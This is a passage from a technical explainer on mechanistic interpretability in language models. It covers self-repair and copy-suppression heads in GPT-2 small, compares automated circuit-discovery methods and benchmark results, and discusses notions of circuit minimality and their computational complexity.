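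contribution = a + γλ

A negative γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Of the ten IOI heads in layers 10 and 11, seven had fitted slopes clearly different from zero, all of them negative. One of the seven is head 10.0, which Wang and colleagues class as a name mover, so name movers and backups are not sharply distinct. Negative name mover 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup 11.2 at −0.13.

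This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves. As a group, the backups contribute 0.57 in the intact model on Gong and colleagues' prompts, so at least some of them belong to the circuit the model uses. A smallest sufficient subgraph could still omit them all.

Self-repair also occurs outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more, and later MLP layers suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

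Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much the correct token's logit fell with the ablated head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

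Some of this repair is a by-product of ablation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets, on average, roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. But rescaling does not explain the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed, the documented backups retained about 80 percent of their growth in importance and stood out even more clearly from other heads.

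### Negative name movers and copy suppression

Negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower that name's logit. Removing them from Wang and colleagues' circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07, so they are the first heads to drop if the goal is only to get the right answer.

The behavior of these heads makes more sense outside IOI. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's training data. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because words that have appeared once are likely to appear again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war" instead. McDougall and colleagues use the term *copy suppression* for this general behavior, in which the head attends to a word that is already in the text and lowers its logit when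 earlier components predict it.

The weights support this account. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96 percent, when the model is predicting the token, the head attends to that same token more than to any other. These are idealised tests on single tokens, and the head's behaviour on real text matches the account less closely.

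To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output. They kept only its attention to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They compared this with mean-ablating the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

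D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The result was 76.9 percent, but only 45 percent when measured by the absolute change in loss. Parts of the same procedure also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads, so the 76.9 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the explanation fits head 10.7. Still, 10.7 scored higher than any other head tested, and few components of any language model have been explained as thoroughly.

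On IOI sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction just as it suppresses "love". The head suppresses a predicted copy whether or not it is correct. It also contributes to self-repair, because it has less to suppress when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads. By contrast, the backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

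### Why a trained model has such parts

**Other tasks.** GPT-2 small learned to predict all kinds of web text, and hardly any of it resembles IOI. A head can therefore hurt performance on IOI, or have no effect on it, and still be useful on other text. The evidence is strongest for head 10.7, which lowers the model's average loss on ordinary text. Half of that reduction comes from 5 percent of predictions, and the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them.

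The backups also seem to move names when nothing has been ablated. Rushing and Nanda report cases of this on general text. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names in IOI as well. This suggests that the backups are able to move names but usually don't because the name movers have already done so.

Rushing and Nanda link this to the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which holds that each layer refines a rough version of the final prediction. If one head fails to copy the name, the name is still missing from that rough version and a later head can add it, even if no head developed specifically as a backup. They also note evidence against the hypothesis as a general account, since previous token heads and induction heads do not appear to be repaired in this way.

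McDougall and colleagues suggest that copying heads may form first and suppression heads later, to limit the copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) observed this order in Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily give the repeated name in IOI a higher probability than the indirect object. In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy at choosing between the two names falls to 32 percent, while the loss on general text keeps improving. Heads that copy the repeated name contribute to the errors, since replacing their outputs with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80.

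The head that most strongly lowers the repeated name in the mature model barely lowers it at this stage, and gives less than 1 percent of its attention to the repeated mention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the mature version of this head into the early model, and did the same in two larger models. This alone produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement the models would make by the end of training. The result supports the proposed order, but this head suppresses the wrong name, so the result does not show that head 10.7, which suppresses the right name, formed for the same reason.

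Another possible reason GPT-2 suppresses copies is that it uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the output, which gives it a built-in tendency to repeat the current token. McDougall and colleagues found their clearest negative heads in models that share the matrix this way, but they also found weaker ones in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads limit the model's loss on wrong predictions by making it less confident. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, so extra confidence lowers the loss only slightly when the model is right and raises it much more when it is wrong. With only two candidate tokens, moving from 98 to 99 percent confidence lowers the loss by 0.01 if the model is right and raises it by 0.69 if it is wrong. The move reduces the average loss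 only if the model is wrong less than about 1.5 percent of the time.

McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small's predictions more spread out and less overconfident, and that it stands out from other heads in both respects. But any head that suppresses likely tokens would tend to have this effect. They point out that better calibration could be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

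Many models train with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. This should favor models that develop backups for the missing activations, and Wang and colleagues suggested that it caused the backups they found. McGrath and colleagues consider the idea disproved because their model repaired itself despite training without dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 small. Testing that would require training the same model with and without it.

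McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, creating a natural form of dropout. Nobody has tested this directly. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, even when nothing has been ablated. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout in these two designs may be the reason. If so, dropout may encourage backups but discourage corrections, since a correction does harm whenever dropout removes the output it was meant to correct. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 would then have formed despite dropout.

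## How automatic methods search for a circuit

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through many rounds of path patching. Automatic methods replace this work with a search over the edges of the model's graph. Most of them treat each edge as a switch, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) set out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Let z(u) be what component u outputs in the current run, and z′(u) what it outputs on a corrupted prompt. Let i(u,v) be 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if not. Each component v then receives

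input to v = Σ over earlier u of [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

Setting every switch to 1 gives the intact model running on the clean prompt, and setting them all to 0 gives the model running on the corrupted prompt.

### The common problem

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes the goal as a minimal subgraph that keeps performance within a margin ε. One can also fix the number of edges and minimise the mismatch with the model, or trade the two off:

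minimise: mismatch(model, circuit) + λ · size of circuit

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 subgraphs. An exact search is intractable, so every method below is approximate, and none guarantees that its circuit is the smallest.

The result of the search depends heavily on how one measures mismatch. In the made-up model from the first section, routes A and B each add 3 to the logit difference and N subtracts 2. Suppose the two names are the only possible answers. One measure is the KL divergence from the model's output distribution p to the circuit's distribution q, Σ p log(p/q). Another is the *label loss*, −log q(right name), which does not depend on the model's confidence.

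| Circuit | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Label loss | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five components | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Routes A and B | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| Route A | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.012 |

The circuit in use has the lowest KL divergence because it matches the model exactly. Dropping N lowers the label loss, because the right name becomes more probable without it. All three circuits have the same accuracy, so with any penalty on size, the search keeps only one route.

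A size penalty can also outweigh the KL divergence. Route A uses three fewer components and adds only 0.012 to the divergence, so it scores better when the penalty exceeds about 0.004 per component. Matching the whole output therefore leads to the circuit the model uses only if the size penalty is small.

### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the usual manual procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works as follows:

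1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, switch off one incoming edge and measure the KL divergence between the intact model and what remains.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge off for good. Otherwise restore it. Then try the next edge.

In the made-up model, ACDC keeps all five components at a threshold of 0.01, since removing N raises the divergence by 0.020 and breaking either route raises it by 0.24. At a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes N. It can then remove route A, because doing so lowers the divergence from 0.020 to 0.012. It keeps route B, because removing that too would raise the divergence by 0.59. If ACDC had tried route B first, it would have kept route A instead. ACDC can therefore return the circuit in use or either of the smallest sufficient subgraphs,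 depending on the threshold and the order in which it tries the edges. The threshold also limits only the increase from each removal, so many small increases can add up to a large mismatch.

ACDC behaves similarly on GPT-2 small. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI with the logit difference as the objective, it missed the negative name movers. With the KL divergence it recovered them, but only at very small thresholds. On another task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

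ACDC is slow because it runs the model separately for each edge. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) found that it took more than five hours on 200 IOI examples using one H100 GPU.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges at once. Let L be a loss, such as minus the logit difference, and let ∇L(v) be its gradient with respect to the input of component v. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that input changes slightly. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies this rate by the change that patching would cause:

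score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L(v)

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. One run on the corrupted prompt gives every z′(u), and one forward and backward pass on the clean prompt gives every z(u) and every gradient. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Hanna and colleagues point out that this keeps edges that oppose the answer, and that ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better but omits these edges.

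EAP's estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in exact patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP still recovered published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The published circuits are imperfect, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test of faithfulness.

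The formula gives an edge a score of 0 wherever the gradient is zero, even if patching the edge would change the output. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and is flat above that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching it would lower the logit difference by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge at 0. If the loss is the KL divergence from the intact model, every edge scores 0, because the loss is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero.

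Hanna and colleagues address this with *integrated gradients*. Their method, EAP-IG, feeds the model m blends of the corrupted and clean input embeddings and averages the gradients:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(v) at corrupted + (k/m)(clean − corrupted), for k = 1, …, m

They use m = 5. If the activation in the example moves in proportion to the blend, the five gradients are taken at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.4. The estimated fall in the logit difference is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, close to the true value of 1.

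On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP underrated the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, but EAP-IG did not. EAP-IG's improvement over EAP was smaller on IOI, where circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60 percent of the model's logit difference. Circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 80 percent.

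*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a second-order correction to the estimate. But even exact scores measure each edge's effect separately, so they can badly underrate edges that compensate for each other.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues deal with such interactions by adjusting all the switches together. In their method, *Edge Pruning*, each switch can take any value between 0 and 1, so a component receives a blend of the clean and corrupted signals. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the switches to reduce

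loss = KL divergence from the model + penalty for missing a sparsity target

The target rises during training, and random noise in the switches tends to push them close to 0 or 1. At the end, a cut-off turns each switch fully on or off.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates. They used 200 examples for the search and removed about 96.6 percent of edges. The KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP, while guessing between the two names gives 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and EAP took 21 seconds.

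Edge Pruning also scales to larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions like "(True and False) or True". The circuit was right on 79.25 percent of prompts and the full model on 82 percent. Despite their similar accuracy, the two gave the same answer on only 90 percent of prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the edges that mattered most to the model also mattered to the circuits. But removing some edges slightly affected a circuit without affecting the model. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the circuits may lack the model's backup components, as one would expect of a sufficient subgraph smaller than the circuit the model uses.

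### DiscoGP and running a circuit alone

In all the methods so far, a removed edge still carries a signal from the corrupted prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue that this makes the test too easy. On IOI, the signals on clean and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Their method, DiscoGP, sets removed edges to zero instead. It learns switches for individual weights as well as for edges, and it minimises

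loss = −log q(model's answer) + λ₁ · (distance of the remainder from guessing) + λ₂ · (share of edges and weights kept)

The first term rewards the circuit for giving the model's answer. The second applies to the *remainder*, the model without the circuit, and is lowest when the remainder gives all candidate answers equal probability. Yu and colleagues call this completeness, but it is closer to necessity as defined earlier. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the same three-part objective to audio models.

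The second term rules out some partial explanations, but it does not guarantee a full one. In the made-up model, it counts against route A alone because the remainder still gives the right name a higher logit. But a circuit of A1, A2, B1 and N meets both requirements while containing only half of route B. It gets the right answer with a logit difference of 1, and its remainder, B2, does nothing without B1.

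Yu and colleagues ran circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small with everything else set to zero. ACDC's circuit chose the right name 51.6 percent of the time, which is about chance. DiscoGP's circuit, with 3 percent of the edges, chose it every time. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that works on its own like this a *sheaf*.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the published IOI circuits miss essential parts of the mechanism. But the two methods may solve different tasks, because a circuit tested with the rest of the model set to zero must also supply whatever makes the model predict a name at all. DiscoGP's circuit contains every MLP layer and more of the early attention heads, which is consistent with this explanation.

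Requiring a circuit to work alone is a stricter test of sufficiency, but passing it is not better evidence that the model uses the circuit. Conmy and colleagues tried an earlier learned-mask method on a control network whose weights they had reset, which removed its trained ability to perform induction. The method could still optimise its objective on this network when removed parts were set to zero, and to some extent when they were replaced with corrupted activations. They infer that learned masks are somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

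### What each method optimises

| Method | Value on removed edges | How it chooses edges | What it tries to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Corrupted activation | Greedy removal, output to input | Whole output distribution, or a task metric |
| EAP | Corrupted activation | Ranking by one gradient | Task metric |
| EAP-IG | Corrupted activation | Ranking by averaged gradients | Task metric or whole output distribution |
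| Edge Pruning | Corrupted activation | Gradient descent on all switches | Whole output distribution |
| DiscoGP | Zero | Gradient descent on all switches | The model's answer, with the remainder reduced to guessing |

Yu and colleagues object to matching the whole output distribution, because a circuit for one task should not have to reproduce the model's unrelated behaviour. This objection is strong when removed edges are set to zero, but weaker when they are patched with values from a corrupted prompt, because those values already supply most of the unrelated behaviour.

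An objective based only on the answer has the opposite weakness. DiscoGP's first term keeps falling as the circuit becomes more confident, even beyond the model's own confidence, so it doesn't reward keeping a head that lowers the right name's logit. Matching the distribution is better for learning how GPT-2 small arrives at its actual output, but the answer is enough for finding a small mechanism that can perform the task.

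### Results on the MIB benchmark

The MIB benchmark tests methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Instead of judging one circuit, Mueller and colleagues ask each method for a series of circuits that contain from 0.1 percent of the edges up to all of them. For each size k they compute

f(k) = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (model's score − score with everything ablated)

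They then summarise the curve in two ways:

- *CPR* (circuit performance ratio) is the area under f. Higher is better, and circuits that outperform the model earn extra credit.
- *CMD* (circuit–model distance) is the area between f and 1. Zero is best, and doing better than the model counts as an error.

Including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges, so methods that select whole components look large and score badly.

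MIB gives only a slight reward for very small circuits, although Chen and colleagues criticise it for rewarding ever smaller ones, as if these must converge on one essential core. The benchmark measures size on a linear scale, so circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges, or about 325 edges in GPT-2 small, account for only 1 percent of the score. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to that size and matched the model perfectly from 2 percent onwards would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than most published results. The benchmark therefore provides little information about circuits small enough for a person to inspect.

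Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of an open competition on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table shows IOI scores for two models, with the earlier baselines for comparison. The ensemble averages three versions of EAP with a form of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. The "stable edges" method drops edges whose effect changes sign across resamples of the data and controls the mix of helpful and harmful edges.

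| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

The ensemble's two scores for GPT-2 small must come from different selections of edges. If f averages 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, yet the CMD is 0.03. One selection closely matches the model's behavior, and the other more than doubles its logit difference, so a circuit that scores well on MIB is "the" IOI circuit only relative to a chosen goal.

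Exact patching does well in GPT-2 small but poorly in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to using fewer examples, because the method is slow, and partly to scoring each edge separately. EAP-IG did best on average among their original baselines, and Makou and colleagues still cited it as the leader in 2026. The competition entries improved on it mainly by combining scores or selecting edges more carefully. Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. For example, the best CMD on the more difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18.

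These results do not include ACDC or DiscoGP. Chen and colleagues describe DiscoGP as the state of the art, but on tests that set removed edges to zero, so the methods cannot all be ranked together. Scores also depend on whether a test keeps only the selected edges or every edge leaving a selected component. Repeated runs of the same method can return different edges.

### Mixing two tasks in the data

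All these methods combine evidence across a dataset and return one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the examples do not share a mechanism. They mixed examples of arithmetic with examples of entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5 percent of edges.

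| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. It is mostly a union of the two single-task circuits: 28 percent of its edges appear in both, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 percent in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore not evidence that the model processes all of its examples the same way. A budget of 5 percent is evidently large enough to include two mechanisms, though a much smaller budget might force the method to drop part of one mechanism.

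The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of IOI and three other tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They compared 21 pairs of IOI variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 3 pairs, one did in 14, and neither did in 4. A circuit found on a broad set of IOI sentences could therefore contain edges that the model needs for only some of those sentences.

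To address this, Rai and colleagues group the examples before the search. They compute EAP-IG scores for each example separately, cluster examples with similar scores and find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and test whether each circuit is more faithful on its own cluster than on the others.

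## What "minimal" can mean and what it costs to prove

None of these search methods guarantees a minimal circuit, and "minimal" itself can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions. All four assume a fixed test that a circuit passes or fails, such as staying within a given distance of the model's output. A circuit that passes is

- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail,
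- *locally minimal* if removing any single component makes it fail,
- *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components, large or small, makes it fail,
- *cardinally minimal* if no circuit in the model passes with fewer components.

As long as the empty circuit fails, each notion implies the ones listed before it. A smallest sufficient subgraph is a cardinally minimal circuit.

### A network with six nodes

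Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four notions with a network that takes two bits, x1 and x2, and combines six nodes by XOR (⊕). The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so any bit XORed with itself gives 0. The nodes are

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = 0

The two copies of x1 cancel, as do the two copies of x1 ⊕ x2, so the network outputs x2. Leaving a node out has the same effect as setting it to 0, so a circuit passes the test if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 on all four inputs. Of the 64 sets of nodes, 16 pass.

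| Notion | Sets that meet it | A set that meets it but not the next notion |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | 8 | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | (the one set is v1 alone) |

The full set of six nodes is quasi-minimal because removing v1 leaves an output of 0 on every input. It is not locally minimal, because removing v6 changes nothing. The set v1, v2, v3 is locally minimal, because removing any one node gives a wrong output, but it is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which passes. The pair v2, v4 is subset-minimal because it computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 and neither node can do this alone, but it is still larger than the set containing only v1. The set v1 to v5 is locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output, although Hadad and colleagues offer it as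 a set that is only quasi-minimal.

Setting any one of v1 to v5 to 0 in the intact network changes its output, so the circuit in use has five nodes. Nodes v2 and v3 belong to it even though they cancel each other, because the correct output depends on that cancellation. Without v2, the network outputs x1 ⊕ x2, whereas someone who had explained the network by v1 alone would have expected no change.

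The pair v2, v4 is an even worse guide to the intact network. It shares no nodes with the smallest circuit and computes x2 in a different way. It also doesn't act as a backup. If v1 is missing, v2 to v5 together cancel out and the network outputs 0 on every input, even though it still contains four pairs that could compute x2.

### Search procedures and their cost

The cost of a search depends mainly on how many times it has to run the test. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced quasi-minimality for circuits because a binary search can find such a circuit very cheaply:

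1. Put the components in any order, remove the first half, and test what remains.
2. If it passes, remove more components from the order. If it fails, put some back.
3. Continue until removing the first k components passes and removing one more fails.

The extra component in the last step is the one whose removal breaks the circuit. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the search takes about 15 checks. But the circuit it returns can be large. On the six-node network, with the nodes ordered v1 to v6, the search makes two checks and returns all six nodes.

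A single pass of a greedy search like ACDC takes one check per component. It does not guarantee local minimality, because a component that was essential early in the pass may become removable later. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing does guarantee it. In the worst case each pass removes only one component, so the number of checks grows with the square of the number of components. For GPT-2 small, that could be about 528 million checks.

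Even this exhaustive search can stop too early, because it never tries removing two nodes at once. On the six-node network, it removes v6 and then stops with v1 to v5 remaining, whatever order it tries the nodes in. Hadad and colleagues construct infinitely many networks with the same problem by adding pairs of units that cancel exactly, as in x + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Trained models contain approximate versions of this cancellation. For example, Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other.

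Stopping early gives the circuit that the model uses in this case, but not in general, since ACDC can drop a whole route from the made-up IOI model. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria in the IOI paper, including minimality, even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

### Monotonic tests and blocking sets

Stronger guarantees are possible if the test is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. A single greedy pass then ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the pass ended with a circuit C, but a smaller part of C also passed. Some component of C lies outside that part. When the search tried removing this component, the remaining circuit still contained the whole passing part, so by monotonicity it passed too. The search would therefore have removed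 the component, so it could not be in C.

The test on the six-node network is not monotonic, since v1 passes alone but fails when v2 is added. In the made-up IOI model, monotonicity depends on how the test defines passing. If a circuit passes by giving the right name the higher logit, the test is monotonic, because a complete route adds 3 to the logit difference and N subtracts only 2. If a circuit must come within 25 percent of the intact model's score of 4, the test is not monotonic, because route A passes with 3 but fails when adding N lowers its score to 1. Components that reduce the logit difference can therefore break monotonicity when the test requires a close match to the model's score.

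Hadad and colleagues prove that one kind of test is always monotonic. In this test, the circuit must match the model on every input in some region, while the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that inputs from the same or a larger region can produce. If we add a component to a circuit that passes, that component now always has its true value. The test already allowed that value, so the test of the larger circuit includes no new cases. The proof requires that values from different inputs can be mixed freely. A network with two nodes that always agree, like v2 and v3, does not meet this condition.

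With a monotonic test, one can also look for a cardinally minimal circuit without trying every subset. A *blocking set* is a set of components that no passing circuit can do without entirely. If the made-up IOI model only has to prefer the right name, a blocking set must include a component from each route. The smallest ones are

{A1, B1}, {A1, B2}, {A2, B1}, {A2, B2}

A circuit passes exactly when it contains at least one member of every blocking set. No single component does this, but route A and route B each do so with two components. Finding a smallest passing circuit therefore means finding a smallest set that overlaps with every blocking set. This is a well-known problem called *minimum hitting set*. It is hard in the worst case, but good solvers exist.

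The algorithm lists blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and after each round it finds the smallest set that shares at least one component with each of them. If that set passes the test, it is provably a smallest circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. This guarantee requires monotonicity. On the six-node network, removing any one of v1 to v5 breaks the output, so the algorithm would treat each of them as a blocking set and return all five as the smallest circuit, although v1 alone is enough.

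### Provable circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried these searches on four small image networks, whose components were neurons or convolutional filters. The ordinary version tests a circuit on three sample images. The provable version tests it on all images within a small distance of each sample, using a *verifier*, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. In both versions, the circuit's output for the right class must stay within a fixed distance of the model's. For TaxiNet, which guides a taxiing aircraft and has no classes, the test applies to its single numerical output.

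| Network | Components | Average size, ordinary search | Share of these that hold on all nearby images | Average size, provable search | Time for provable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (taxiing) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

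Most of the ordinary circuits fail on some image that is almost identical to one they passed on. Circuits that also pass on these near-identical images need only one to three more components on average, but finding them takes minutes instead of a fraction of a second. Ordinary circuits are therefore small partly because they are tested on too few inputs.

Hadad and colleagues compared the guarantees on 50 digit images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave 6,579 candidate sets per image. The binary search finished first and gave the largest circuits. The greedy search gave smaller ones, and in some runs their size matched the lower bound from the blocking sets. In one run, the empty circuit passed the test, and they excluded it.

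These methods are far from being usable on language models. GPT-2 small has nearly six trillion sets of three edges, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

### Which questions are intractable

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of these problems are hard for any algorithm. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with individual neurons as components. Except in the patching problems, they set the neurons outside a circuit to zero.

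| Question | On one given input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
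| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | polynomial time | open |

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves an *NP-hard* problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. A proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem can be checked quickly. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, but checking it on all inputs is itself hard. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is therefore a problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which is believed to be harder than NP. *#P* is the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems.

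Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Under the same kind of assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Adolfi and colleagues infer that fast methods like ACDC probably find something closer to quasi-minimal circuits, which have one part whose removal is known to break the circuit and an unknown number of superfluous parts. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit of any size.

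These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The results also leave several useful things possible:

- The NP-complete problems can be translated into logical formulas and given to existing solvers, which often do well in practice.
- One can check whether the output on a given input survives every possible knockout within a small group of components. For the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, this means 256 combinations per sentence.
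- A locally minimal circuit for a given set of inputs takes at most a quadratic number of checks, each of which needs only ordinary runs of the model.

### Looking for all the minimal circuits

The six-node network has five subset-minimal circuits, and finding one does not show that the others exist. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a policy to propose sets of components, aiming to find all the subset-minimal circuits. A penalty on size would not achieve this, because it favours the smallest circuit over larger ones that are also minimal.

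Instead, they reward each proposal for what its batch would lose without it. If the test is monotonic, a set that passes also guarantees that every larger set containing it passes. The batch's value is the probability that a random set is one of those it guarantees, where the random set includes each component with probability 0.7. Take a batch of three proposals in the made-up IOI model, when it only has to prefer the right name:

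| Proposal | Reward |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0.7² × 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.07 |
| A1, A2, N | 0 |
| B1, B2 | 0.7² × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.25 |

The set with N gets no reward because A1 and A2 already guarantee everything it does. Route B gets the most because it overlaps little with anything else in the batch. Training therefore favors proposals that have no superfluous parts and differ from the rest.

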